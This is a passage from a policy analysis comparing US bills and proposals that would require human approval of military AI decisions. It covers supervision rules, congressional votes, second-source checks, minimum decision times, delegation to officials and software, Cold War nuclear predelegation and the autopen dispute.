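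Kelly's design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only when the system's design makes them appropriate. Gillibrand's wording is better because it requires the person in charge to have both the authority and the "practical ability" to pause or override the system. An officer who is legally entitled to stop an attack but learns of it two seconds before impact has the authority but not the practical ability. However, Gillibrand's bill requires these powers only "as appropriate to the application".

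The Patriot air-defence system shows how supervision can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to react before the battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The US Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would need a deliberate human step. ARI recounts that an officer later took that step without meaning to approve an attack. The officer ordered launchers to "ready" only to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked a friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

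A supervision rule therefore needs to cover the controls as well as the chain of command. The HALO Act does this by requiring an interface that clearly separates what the operator must do from what the weapon will do by itself. It also covers lost communications, when nobody can stop the weapon. An uncrewed weapon that loses its link may not attack a target unless an authorised person has already selected it.

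### A vote of the legislature

Gillibrand's bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons but let the Secretary ask Congress to allow a particular one. The Secretary would have to explain why a weapon with a human in the loop could not do the job, and include a legal opinion and a plan to prevent accidental escalation. The armed forces could field the weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set". The President signs a joint resolution like any other law, so it avoids the doubts about the concurrent resolution on the Iran war. The authorisation would expire after three years.

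The bill moves the resolution out of committee after 20 days, so that a committee cannot block the request by ignoring it, and limits Senate debate to ten hours. But the weapon stays banned if nobody introduces the resolution within 30 days or if either chamber votes no.

The Coons-Reed bill instead treats silence as consent. Its restrictions would not apply to a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary reviews it, finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notifies the defence committees, and none of them objects within 30 days. A busy committee could let a weapon through by failing to act in time. An objection might also be legally weak, because a single committee blocking executive action closely resembles the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

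Gillibrand's version is the hardest to satisfy by accident, but members of Congress could still vote without knowing much. The supporting material goes into a classified annex. The bill also prescribes the resolution's exact wording, which identifies the weapon only by the date of the Secretary's request. This wording conflicts with the requirement to name the weapon and its missions, and would prevent voters from telling what their representatives had approved.

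### A check against a second source

All of the forms described so far can fail if the approving official sees only what the AI system shows. Beyer's bill would address this by requiring a commander or operator, for five years after it became law, to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

The text is looser than Axios's summary of it as a check against a non-AI source. An AI-written intelligence report would qualify if an analyst had added a paragraph to it, and the same drone video in which the AI had found the target probably would too. Looking at the video again could reveal that the system had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, but not that a former barracks had become a school if nothing in the picture showed the change.

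A second source is a useful check only if it could be right when the first is wrong. A better rule would require that the second source not depend on the same sensor, database or model as the first. Officers would find this rule harder to apply, because AI now processes so much intelligence that they may not know where a report came from. A record of each report's origin would help, but the Department would have to start keeping it before the check began.

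The five-year limit gives the armed forces time to learn how often the systems are wrong, but the duty would end then even if the error rate had not improved. The bill requires one report to Congress, within a year, on how far its procedures have prevented or delayed the use of force. It does not require the Secretary to count how many of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes, a figure Congress would need to decide whether to keep the check.

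### A minimum time to decide

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. The rule would exclude defensive systems that have to react immediately.

ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a situation, citing a laboratory study of automated driving and a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe. In less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. A driver taking back control needs to know where the other cars are, but an officer also needs to judge whether the target is lawful and how many civilians are nearby, which surely takes longer.

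ARI's own account of the Patriot accidents also counts against a five-second minimum. It concludes that when an attack leaves ten seconds or less, an operator cannot really process and override the system's recommendation. ARI accepts that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and clear information, but a government could still use the figure to justify very fast approvals. At five seconds each, one officer could approve the first 1,000 targets of the Iran war in about 83 minutes. Israeli personnel reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, four times the proposed minimum, and critics already regard that as far too short.

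The proposal is easier to check than the other forms because anyone with the logs can measure the time between a recommendation and an approval, whereas whether a commander exercised "ultimate discretion" is a matter of opinion. The law would still have to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. If the weapon then fires unless someone objects, the rule only gives a supervisor five seconds to intervene. ARI wants a person to authorise the attack, so the weapon should not fire until someone does. Longer minimums would also make sense for less urgent decisions, such as several minutes before an attack on a building that has stood for years.

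### The decision to go to war

Most of these provisions apply to a system or an engagement. None of the six bills requires anyone to approve a decision to begin a war, and none sets rules for making commitments to other states.

The HALO Act comes nearest to such a requirement. It prohibits AI uses that result in "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions critical to informing or executing the President's decisions. Its example is nuclear weapons, but the wording is general, and by itself it might stop the Pentagon from sending the President an AI forecast that nobody had reviewed. But a later section exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably covers most forecasting and analysis tools. Even without the exemption, the clause would require only that a person take part in the decision, and a President who went to war on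 a model's recommendation would meet that requirement.

Gillibrand's policy on "decisions involving the use of force" binds the Defense Department but not the President, though its wording seems broad enough to include a decision to go to war. The Secretary could designate a forecasting system as high-consequence because it risked "strategic surprise", and a senior official would then have to approve the system, but not the war. Kelly's bill defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target. The Beyer bill applies to any use of force that involves an AI-enabled system, but it requires the Secretary to identify only commanders and operators. The Coons-Reed bill exempts systems that are not weapons from its reviews, and Slotkin's bill covers only nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

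Some of these forms would transfer well to decisions to use force. A statute could require a senior official to approve a forecasting model in writing before its estimates reach the President. It could also require that any warning of an imminent attack rest partly on evidence that did not come from an AI system.

The table compares the eight forms as the proposals present them.

| Form | Text | Who acts | When | Main weakness |
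|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine decision | Coons-Reed: no AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Whoever already holds the power | At the decision | The person may simply follow the AI's advice |
| Sign-off on each decision | HALO Act: a commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" | Designated commander | Before or during an attack | One name can cover a large class of attacks |
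| Written approval of a system | Gillibrand: a senior official "determines in writing" that requirements are met | Under Secretary, Vice Chairman or higher | Before deployment | Checks apply only "as appropriate" |
| Standing authorisation within limits | Gillibrand: defined limits of time, place and operation | Official or commander who sets the limits | Before the mission | No maximum area or duration |
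| Supervision with power to stop | Kelly: ability to supervise, intervene or terminate | Commander or operator | During the attack | The attack proceeds if nobody reacts in time |
| Vote of the legislature | Gillibrand: joint resolution for a particular autonomous weapon | Congress and the President | Before fielding, and again after three years | Members may know little about the weapon |
| Check against a second source | Beyer: a source "not exclusively generated" by AI | Commander or operator | For each target, for five years | The second source may share the first one's error |
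| Minimum time to decide | ARI: at least five seconds | Operator | Immediately before the attack | The operator can wait without thinking |

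## Deciding which decisions and which uses of AI are covered

After choosing the form of an approval requirement, a drafter must specify which decisions are critical enough to need approval and how much AI must contribute to a decision before the rule applies. A mistake in either definition can make the rule largely ineffective. For example, a rule that covers only attacks doesn't require anyone to approve an AI-drafted ceasefire, and an aide can avoid a rule that covers only machine-written text by retyping the text.

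### Which decisions are critical

A statute can set out a closed list of the decisions it covers, such as using a nuclear weapon, attacking another state's territory for the first time or signing a ceasefire. An officer can usually tell at once whether a decision is on the list, and a minister can't quietly remove one. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and governments can relabel what they are doing. The Trump administration avoided the 60-day limit on the Iran war by arguing that a ceasefire had ended "hostilities", and lawyers could make similar arguments about the wording of a new list.

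A consequence test instead covers any decision likely to kill more than a set number of people, escalate a conflict or create lasting obligations. The death threshold is the easiest to apply, because armed forces already estimate civilian deaths before many planned strikes. To identify lasting obligations, a lawyer can check the draft agreement for how long it lasts and how a party may leave it. This check would miss a text like the Helsinki Final Act, which created no legal duty but mattered for decades.

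Escalation is much harder to measure because it depends on how an opponent will react, and an official may well ask an AI system to predict that. If the system wrongly predicts a mild reaction, its error puts the decision below the threshold and removes the human approval that was meant to check the system. A drafter can avoid this by basing the threshold on facts that need no forecast, such as whether the target lies in a nuclear-armed state or whether the two countries are already fighting.

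The third method is to let an official designate the decisions or systems that need approval. The official can add a new kind of operation within days and keep sensitive categories secret, but usually heads the department that would have to obey the rule. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes "speed wins" from the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. A Secretary who holds that view would probably designate as little as possible.

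Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill combines the three methods. It applies them to uses of AI, where a war powers law would apply them to decisions. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to set up a process for designating "high-consequence" applications and would have to include five categories:

- AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon, or that launches or detonates one
- AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
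- AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Department's own systems
- autonomous weapon systems, including those that an operator supervises
- AI that the Department uses for certain analysis of people inside the United States

The Secretary could then add any category that poses a material risk of harms such as death, unlawful use of force or "strategic surprise".

This structure is sensible because the Secretary can lengthen the list but can't shorten it. The test for adding a category has a gap, though, because it covers only what would happen if the system malfunctioned, or if someone misused it or used it outside its approved limits. A forecasting model could qualify because a false forecast might lead to a surprise attack, but the test doesn't cover the risk that an accurate forecast might persuade a President to start a war.

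The bill's definitions also list "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" and critical logistics as examples of high-consequence uses, but neither is among the five compulsory categories, so a Secretary could treat them as optional. Adding them to the compulsory list would remove that discretion.

The bill leaves a larger gap by covering only the Department of Defense's uses of AI. An intelligence agency could supply the forecast that leads to a war, and diplomats draft most agreements. Congress could cover all of them in one law. The compromise defence bill of December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has separate divisions for the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

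### Sorting systems by risk

A legislature may prefer to cover many systems and put heavier duties on the dangerous ones. The Coons-Reed bill, also from the U.S. Senate, takes this approach with two "levels of human judgment". An autonomous weapon is at Level 1 if its failure to act as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Nearly anything that fires live ammunition would be at Level 2.

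The bill has a separate scale for "artificial intelligence capabilities", a term it does not define. A capability is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to data or operational support. It is at Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would "severely affect" the Department's ability to carry out the mission the capability serves. A tool whose failure would do moderate damage fits neither level. The scale does not mention deaths, so a chatbot that reads soldiers' medical records is at Level 2, while a tool that ranks targets reaches Level 2 only if its failure would severely affect its mission.

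Both scales depend on a system failing to act as designed, which is a poor test for forecasts. A model that gives an 80 per cent chance of attack has not necessarily failed if no attack comes, since it also gave a 20 per cent chance of that. Officials could start a war based on such a forecast even if the system worked as designed.

The levels also make little difference, because the bill requires the same two reviews at both and adds only a privacy assessment for AI capabilities at Level 2. Its exemption for systems that are not weapons may remove most planning and intelligence software from the reviews. If Congress wants levels, it should attach a different duty to each. For example, it could require an Under Secretary to approve tools that recommend targets and a lower official to approve tools that schedule fuel deliveries.

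Counting users is a simpler way to sort systems, but it can select the wrong ones. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and a system is major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The threshold would exclude a model that helps a dozen planners decide whether an enemy is about to attack, but could include a popular tool for formatting slides.

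### How much AI involvement is enough

One possible trigger is that an AI system *generated* the material on which the official acts. This is easy to apply when a model has written an order or a treaty clause and the software has kept a log, but it becomes unclear once people edit the text. A diplomat might keep eight pages of a model's draft and rewrite two. If the law required approval only for text "exclusively" generated by AI, an official could avoid the requirement by writing a single sentence.

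A rule can also apply when AI *materially influenced* the decision. This is closer to the actual concern, since a short summary can change a decision more than a long draft. But influence is hard to establish. A President might read an AI forecast, an ambassador's cable and a letter from an allied leader on the same morning, and sincerely believe afterwards that the forecast made no difference. No one could check this, because no one can observe what the President would have decided without the forecast.

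A statute could use an objective standard, covering an AI output if a reasonable official would consider it important to the decision. Lawyers could apply this standard before the decision, without having to know what the President was thinking. American courts use a similar standard in securities law, where companies must disclose material facts and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.

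Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's 2026 bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update the Pentagon's policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would cover both weapons and AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, such as those for operational planning, target development, recommending engagements and "weaponeering" (choosing the munition for a target).

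In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a "big change" in how planners use software. They used to ask it how to destroy a given target, and Clark says they now ask it which targets to attack. Traditional planning also involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, and a single tool can replace much of that checking with a result that nobody can fully explain.

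The three verbs in the House text are alternatives, and "support" is the weakest. A system that supports a decision is covered even if it does not influence the decision, so "materially" does not narrow the provision. For example, a tool that predicts how much fuel a bomber squadron will need supports an operational decision about force. To set a materiality threshold, a drafter would have to delete "support" or apply "materially" to it as well.

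The committee leaves it to the Secretary to narrow what is covered. The Secretary must sort the systems by "mission context, autonomy, human involvement, and operational consequence", then set approval requirements for each category that are "appropriate and operationally responsive". A Secretary could require a general's signature for target recommendations and almost nothing for fuel estimates, but could also require almost nothing for either. Congress would receive reports twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the Department had approved, restricted or suspended, so lawmakers could at least see if it had approved them all.

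Liang describes the House version as more deferential to the Pentagon than the Senate's. On 5 June 2026, the day the House committee approved its bill, Trump signed a memorandum that also told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Under either instruction, the Pentagon would define the categories itself. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, supports oversight of planning tools but expects officials to struggle to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve. Categories that the Secretary can revise are easier to loosen as tools improve than a statutory list, but they are also easier to weaken.

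The word "intended" avoids the need to prove that a system influenced a decision, because an official can check the system's purpose before anyone uses it. But that purpose can change, which Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call "intention creep" in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. Their example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. People approving the original use would not have considered targeting. The problem is worse for general-purpose language models, because their developers intend them for almost anything. The definition should therefore cover systems that people intend to use *or actually use* for these decisions, and a new use should require a new approval.

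### Broad triggers and retyped text

AI is now hard to separate from the rest of military work. Assaad and Dorsey write that armed forces around the world already use it in intelligence gathering, surveillance, targeting, logistics and decision support. One intelligence report might combine a machine translation of an intercepted call, a satellite image labelled by software and a language model's summary of both. If any contribution from AI triggers the rule, nearly every strike will need approval, and so will many routine decisions that rely on the same reports.

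In the Iran war, a broad trigger for human approval would probably have applied to most of the roughly 340 targets American forces struck on an average day. Officers would have had to review strikes where AI had only translated a place name as well as those where it had chosen the building, and officials who have to approve everything soon spend less time on each approval.

A narrow trigger would save that time but would be easy to avoid. Suppose a rule applies to AI-generated target lists. An analyst reads a list, retypes the top five entries into an order and sends the order to the commander. The order contains no AI-generated text, even though every target in it came from the system. The analyst may not be trying to evade the rule, since rewriting other people's material is a normal part of the job. A spoken briefing has the same effect and leaves even less evidence.

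American rules require an official who paraphrases classified information in a new document to carry the classification over to it. A statute could treat AI output the same way, by requiring anyone who relies on it in a new document to mark that document and identify the system. An order based on AI output would then carry the mark however many times people retyped it.

Marking would prevent this information from being lost by accident and make deliberate evasion a breach of a clear rule. It would not show the commander how important the AI's contribution was. Most documents would probably carry the mark within a few months, and readers might stop noticing it. The mark would have to show which of the five steps the system performed, so that a commander could distinguish a translated phrase from a recommended target.

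### A rule for the decision, whether or not anyone used AI

A legislature could avoid these problems by dropping the AI trigger and requiring approval for every critical decision, including those officials reached without AI. Nobody would gain by hiding the use of AI, and investigators wouldn't have to prove that it influenced anyone. This approach also fits the best arguments for a requirement, since voters need someone to hold accountable for a war whether or not the government used AI.

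Requiring human approval for rare decisions, whether or not AI was used, adds little work. A government starts few wars and signs few major agreements in a year, and officials rely on AI-processed information in so many of these decisions that limiting the rule to AI-assisted ones would exclude hardly any. The rule can still require the decision papers to state what AI contributed, which takes one line if it contributed nothing.

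A rule that required only a signature on a decision to go to war would largely repeat the Constitution. To be useful, the rule would also have to require that certain information accompany the decision, including any AI forecast and the names of the people who checked it.

A drafter may also have to keep the AI trigger to get enough votes, because some lawmakers who would support a rule about AI might oppose a general limit on the President's power to use force. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported that the compromise defence bill contains no restrictions on the Iran war.

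The approach works less well for engagement decisions. A commander already approves most planned strikes, so a rule requiring approval of all strikes would mainly add paperwork. The new danger is that the tool may repeat one error across hundreds of targets, and an official can find that error only by examining the tool. There may also be no separate human decision to approve. If two uncrewed submarines start shooting at each other, a rule about decisions to use force applies only if it also covers the earlier decision to deploy them with permission to fire.

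It is better to use both kinds of rule. For starting a war or making a major commitment, the law should cover the decision itself and require disclosure of any AI use. For engagements, it should cover systems that recommend or attack targets, and whether a system is covered should depend on how people actually use it.

### Five cases

The choice of definition matters most in cases like these:

1. *The brief*: a language model condenses forty intelligence reports into two pages, which a commander reads before approving a deadly strike.
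2. *The target list*: software ranks 200 possible targets and a commander works down the ranking.
3. *The cyber operation*: military hackers use AI to plan an attack that will shut down part of another country's power grid.
4. *The ceasefire*: a diplomat has a model draft the text, edits it and sends it to the other side, and both governments later sign.
5. *The forecast*: a model predicts an imminent attack, and the President strikes first because of it.

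| Definition | Brief | Target list | Cyber operation | Ceasefire | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list (Gillibrand's five categories) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Consequence test | Covered, because of likely deaths | Covered, because of likely deaths | Depends on an estimate of deaths and escalation | Covered if its obligations last | Covered |
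| Designation by an official | Only if designated | Only if designated | Only if designated | Only if an official has power over diplomacy | Only if designated |
| "Generated by AI" | Covered until an analyst rewrites it | Covered until someone retypes it | Only if AI wrote the plan or code | Unclear after editing | Not covered if an adviser passes it on in other words |
| "Materially influenced by AI" | Open to dispute | Covered | Depends on AI's part in the plan | Open to dispute | Covered, but hard to prove |
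| No AI trigger | Covered if all strikes are | Covered if all strikes are | Covered if the rule includes cyber operations | Covered if the rule includes ceasefires | Covered as a resort to force |
| House wording | Covered if people intended the tool for such decisions | Covered | Unclear whether this is "force" | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Coons-Reed | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt if judged non-lethal | Not covered | Probably exempt |

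The target list is the easiest case, but the Coons-Reed bill probably still doesn't cover it because the bill exempts systems that are not weapons. Removing that exemption for tools that recommend targets would fix this. The brief is harder because the same software may summarise both a strike file and a cafeteria contract. To separate these uses, a rule has to be based on how the software is actually used rather than on what its developer intended.

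The two Senate bills differ on the cyber operation. Gillibrand's wording depends on where the effects will occur, which planners usually know. The Coons-Reed exemption depends on whether someone "reasonably" judges the operation non-lethal. That is harder to judge, because cutting a city's electricity could kill patients in a hospital whose generators fail. Location is therefore the safer test of whether a senior official should look at the plan.

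None of the three congressional texts covers the ceasefire, and none clearly covers the forecast. The House provision is limited to "operational" decisions, which to military planners means decisions about conducting a campaign, not the political choice to begin one. It also directs only the Pentagon to change its policies. A rule that names ceasefires and decisions to start using force would cover both cases, regardless of who wrote the ceasefire text or what persuaded the President.

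Disclosure would still be difficult in the forecast case. An adviser may tell the President that an attack is "very likely" without saying that the judgement came from a model, and the President would have no reason to ask how the model was tested. The law would have to require the people who prepare the briefing to identify the main claims that rest on an AI system's output, including claims they make only in conversation.

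## Naming the approving official and limiting delegation

A law that requires only "human approval" lets a government choose the most junior or most compliant person. The drafter therefore has to name an office and decide whether its holder may delegate the approval.

### Five possible approvers

The President is the obvious choice to approve the largest decisions. Voters can remove a President, and a President who has signed an approval cannot later blame an agency for acting alone. American law already requires presidential approval for covert action, meaning operations in which the government hides its role. The President must find that each operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally tell a few members of Congress beforehand. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) notes that Congress arrived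 at this version of the law after several attempts and more than one scandal.

Presidents have little time and usually no technical training, so they can consider only a few such papers carefully. Their approval also adds no independent check when they want the war themselves. Presidential approval is most useful for decisions that subordinates would otherwise make alone, such as switching on a system that can return fire by itself.

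*A cabinet officer* such as the Secretary of Defense has more time than the President, has a staff of testers and lawyers, and must answer questions from congressional committees, which Presidents almost never do. But a Secretary is less independent, because the President can dismiss one who refuses approval.

Senior commanders are the natural approvers for engagement decisions because they know the forces and the enemy better than most civilians do, and their headquarters work day and night. But they are a poor choice for decisions that could begin a conflict. In *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, Deeks argues that lower officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns. A commander might approve a cyber attack on a rival's air defences without knowing that diplomats are meeting that rival the same week. Deeks adds that delegating war-related decisions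 below the Secretary moves control of war from civilians to the military. This can happen without AI, and the legal scholar Rebecca Ingber observes that Trump, in his first term, passed more power down to lower-level officials and military officers.

The two lowest-ranking officials who could approve a system under Gillibrand's bill are the Under Secretary, a civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a uniformed officer whom the law bars from commanding forces. Either could judge test results, but a drafter who cares about civilian control should name the Under Secretary.

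Two officials who must both approve a decision can catch each other's mistakes, and neither can act alone in anger. But requiring both approvals causes delay, and each official may rely on the other to have read the papers. Two generals who read the same AI summary may also make the same error. Giving each official a different question would be better. The Secretary could decide whether an attack is worth making, while the Pentagon's head of testing certifies that the AI system behind the recommendation has passed tests for that use.

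*Congress* is the most independent of the five and by far the slowest. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress designate high-risk areas of government as "Protected Use Cases" and require the executive branch to get congressional approval before deploying AI in them. This extends the idea behind Gillibrand's joint resolution from single weapons to whole fields. Congressional approval suits choices that can wait months, and Congress would not need to foresee every design decision in a statute.

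*Delegating War Powers*, by Michael Ramsey and Matthew Waxman, shows that Congress authorised the wars in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq, but each time left the President to decide whether and when to fight. The 2002 resolution on Iraq let the President use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate". DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* reports that in 2017 members introduced bills to require a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons, and a committee held the first hearing on the subject in over forty years. Congress did not pass the bills. A law that requires Congress's approval should therefore specify what Congress must approve, such as a named opponent and purpose. Otherwise, members may hand the decision back to the President.

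On balance, the President should approve a resort to force and any system that could start one unattended. A civilian at or near cabinet rank should approve other dangerous systems, and a named commander should approve engagements. Congress is best suited to approving categories of weapon in advance, in addition to exercising its existing power over war.

### What the President may hand down

Naming the President in a statute does not guarantee that the President will decide. Section 301 of Title 3 of the US Code (3 U.S.C. 301), which dates from 1950, lets the President delegate functions that the law assigns to the presidency. It sets four conditions:

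1. The recipient must be the head of a department or agency, or another official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent.
2. The President must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. The President may attach limits and can take the power back at any time.
4. The President remains responsible for what the official does.

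The next section of the Code makes an exception where another law prohibits the delegation. If an approval statute says only that "the President shall approve", the President could give the task to an Under Secretary. To require the President to decide personally, Congress has to prohibit delegation explicitly, as Slotkin's bill does for the Secretary's waiver.

The statute is a weaker limit in military matters because it does not restrict any inherent right the President has to delegate. A President can claim that military orders rest on the constitutional power of command and need not be published. Such delegations are often secret. Presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval, as Deeks recounts in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Deeks has also found that Congress,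 and even the President, do not always know which delegations are in force.

A new President could inherit a standing order without knowing about it. An approval law could make every delegation lapse when a President leaves office, unless the successor renews it in writing. It could also require the White House to give the relevant committees a classified list of delegations.

### Nuclear predelegation in the Cold War

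President Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, mainly in case a Soviet first strike killed him or cut off Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, instructions from 1959 covered an attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the President and responsible defence officials. A commander would have had to judge that the attack was real and that he could not reach anyone in authority in time.

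The arrangement was designed so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying the White House. But a commander who lost contact because of a broken cable might have concluded that the capital had been destroyed. The public also had no way of knowing who could start a nuclear war. The government released the papers only in the 1990s, heavily censored, and they left it unclear how many commanders had the authority. They suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in place. Sources told the newspaper that some elements still existed.

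### When an automated response amounts to delegation

Deeks argues that a government can delegate to a machine in the same way. A President who tells a general to strike back under certain conditions has delegated a decision, because the general must judge whether those conditions exist. If the President instead installs software that makes this judgement and responds, the software does the general's job, so the rules on delegating force should apply to it. Deeks writes only that such automation "may effectively constitute" a delegation of the decision to start a war.

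One of Deeks's examples is a nuclear command system that decides by itself when to launch against an attack it has classified as imminent. Another is a cyber system that responds to an attack on a military base by triggering implants its operators had hidden in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) describes a smaller case from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires a rifle. The Russian robot treats the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots have opened fire, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or injured. As with the uncrewed submarines, the decision that mattered came earlier, when somebody sent out the robots with permission to return fire.

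Deeks has three concerns about delegation even to people: it can weaken civilian command, the subordinate may not do what the President intended, and it can become hard to tell who decided. The last two problems are worse with software. A general who finds an order unclear can ask what the President meant, and a court-martial can question the general afterwards.

Defenders of automated responses can reasonably argue that a state under attack does not start a war by defending itself. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in the *Prize Cases* of 1863 that a President facing invasion "does not initiate the war, but is bound to accept the challenge". On this view, the attacker has begun the war, the President decided on the response when setting the conditions for it, and the machine only carries it out faster.

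This answer is persuasive for a system that shoots down a missile already heading for a ship, because little is left to judge. It fails where the machine must decide whether an attack is happening at all. In the 1863 case nobody doubted that there was a civil war, but on the Estonian border there was only a stumble. The answer is also weaker when the response goes beyond stopping the attack, as destroying equipment inside the attacker's country might. Drafters can reflect these differences in their wording. "Intercept any missile approaching this ship" leaves the system a narrow technical question, while "respond to hostile acts" gives it the judgement that a President or general used to make.

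An automated response may be lawful even if it is a delegation. Ramsey and Waxman find that early Congresses delegated the power to begin a war only rarely and narrowly, but that broad delegation became accepted practice during the Cold War. They do not think this history settles how far the power can be delegated. In all of those precedents, the power was delegated to a person.

### Deeks's proposals to Congress

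Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law modelled on the covert action statute. It would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could seriously damage relations with other states. Before anyone used such a tool, the President would sign an "AI Determination" that described it, named the agencies allowed to use it, and concluded that it was lawful and necessary for national security and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The President would notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes in use.

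Deeks expects this to lead the White House to have lawyers from several agencies review each determination, as they do for covert action. If presidential approval proved too slow, cabinet officers could sign for their own agencies. This would work for target-recommendation software, which several commands may want to update often. It would be a mistake for a tool that could start a conflict, because the President could again say that someone else had approved it.

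Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control and a joint congressional committee on AI. Deeks wrote a brief for the Australian government in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a report edited by Erskine. The brief advises leaders to give clear instructions on whether autonomous systems may use force, and by what standards. It also recommends hesitating to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

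The best objection to the framework law is that it is unclear exactly what the President would be approving. A covert operation is a distinct event. But Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out that battlefield AI may run in the background all day and produce many outputs. Congress would have to define which of them deserved notice. Patel also doubts that members of Congress and their staffs have the expertise to assess technical information even if they received it.

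Approving the tool rather than each output avoids part of this problem, as long as the approval covers only the version of the tool that the President examined. The law should list the events that end an approval, such as a new underlying model, a new kind of target or a serious failure. In Erskine's report, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams similarly recommend deciding in advance which points in a system's life should trigger a new risk assessment. Deeks's plan would still do little if an approved tool's forecast persuaded a President to go to war.

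### The autopen and what counts as a person's own act

The legal history of the autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a pen, helps show what an official has to do personally. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2005) concluded that a President who has decided to approve a bill may direct a subordinate to affix the President's signature, for example by autopen. The office stressed that it was not suggesting that the President could delegate the decision. Barack Obama later used the procedure to sign a bill while abroad.

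The same month, the Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view of appointments that need the Secretary of Defense's approval. A subordinate could sign the document as long as the Secretary had approved each nomination, "individually or in groups". Group approval saves time, but a Secretary who approves a long list may know very little about any one name. A commander who approves targets in batches has the same problem.

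In March 2025 Trump declared some of Joe Biden's pardons void because Biden had used an autopen. Legal experts told PolitiFact that the Constitution does not require a President to sign pardons by hand, and the government took the same view in a 1929 memo. In November Trump extended the claim to every document Biden had signed by autopen, according to The New York Sun's *Trump Declares All Biden Documents Signed With Autopen To Be Null* (2025).

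The more serious accusation was that Biden had not made the decisions himself. According to *What’s Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, the House Oversight Committee accused staff of exercising presidential authority in a report based on interviews with 14 senior aides. Biden told the New York Times that he had made every decision, though for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria and not each name. The law professor Brian Kalt told PolitiFact that to overturn a pardon, the Justice Department would have to prove that Biden did not authorise it. In 2026 the Times reported that prosecutors had shelved their inquiry because they could not identify a crime, but Fox News' *Former DOJ official warns ‘very disturbing things’ happened around Biden’s autopen pardons* cited sources who said it was still open.

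Under the 2005 reasoning, an approval is valid if the official made the decision, even if another person or a machine signed the document. When an AI agent writes an order and operates the autopen, the order is still the Secretary's act if the Secretary read it and chose to issue it. But a Secretary who told the agent to sign any order that meets certain criteria has delegated the decision to software. An approval statute should prohibit this unless it allows predelegation for that kind of order.

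The dispute also shows how hard it is to reconstruct a decision months later. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants of clemency that had skipped the usual review. Confusion about the scope of an order to attack would be much more dangerous. The approval record should include the exact text, the time, the papers the official saw and how the official communicated the decision. A witness could confirm the decision when the official is elsewhere.

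### What the approver needs in order to decide

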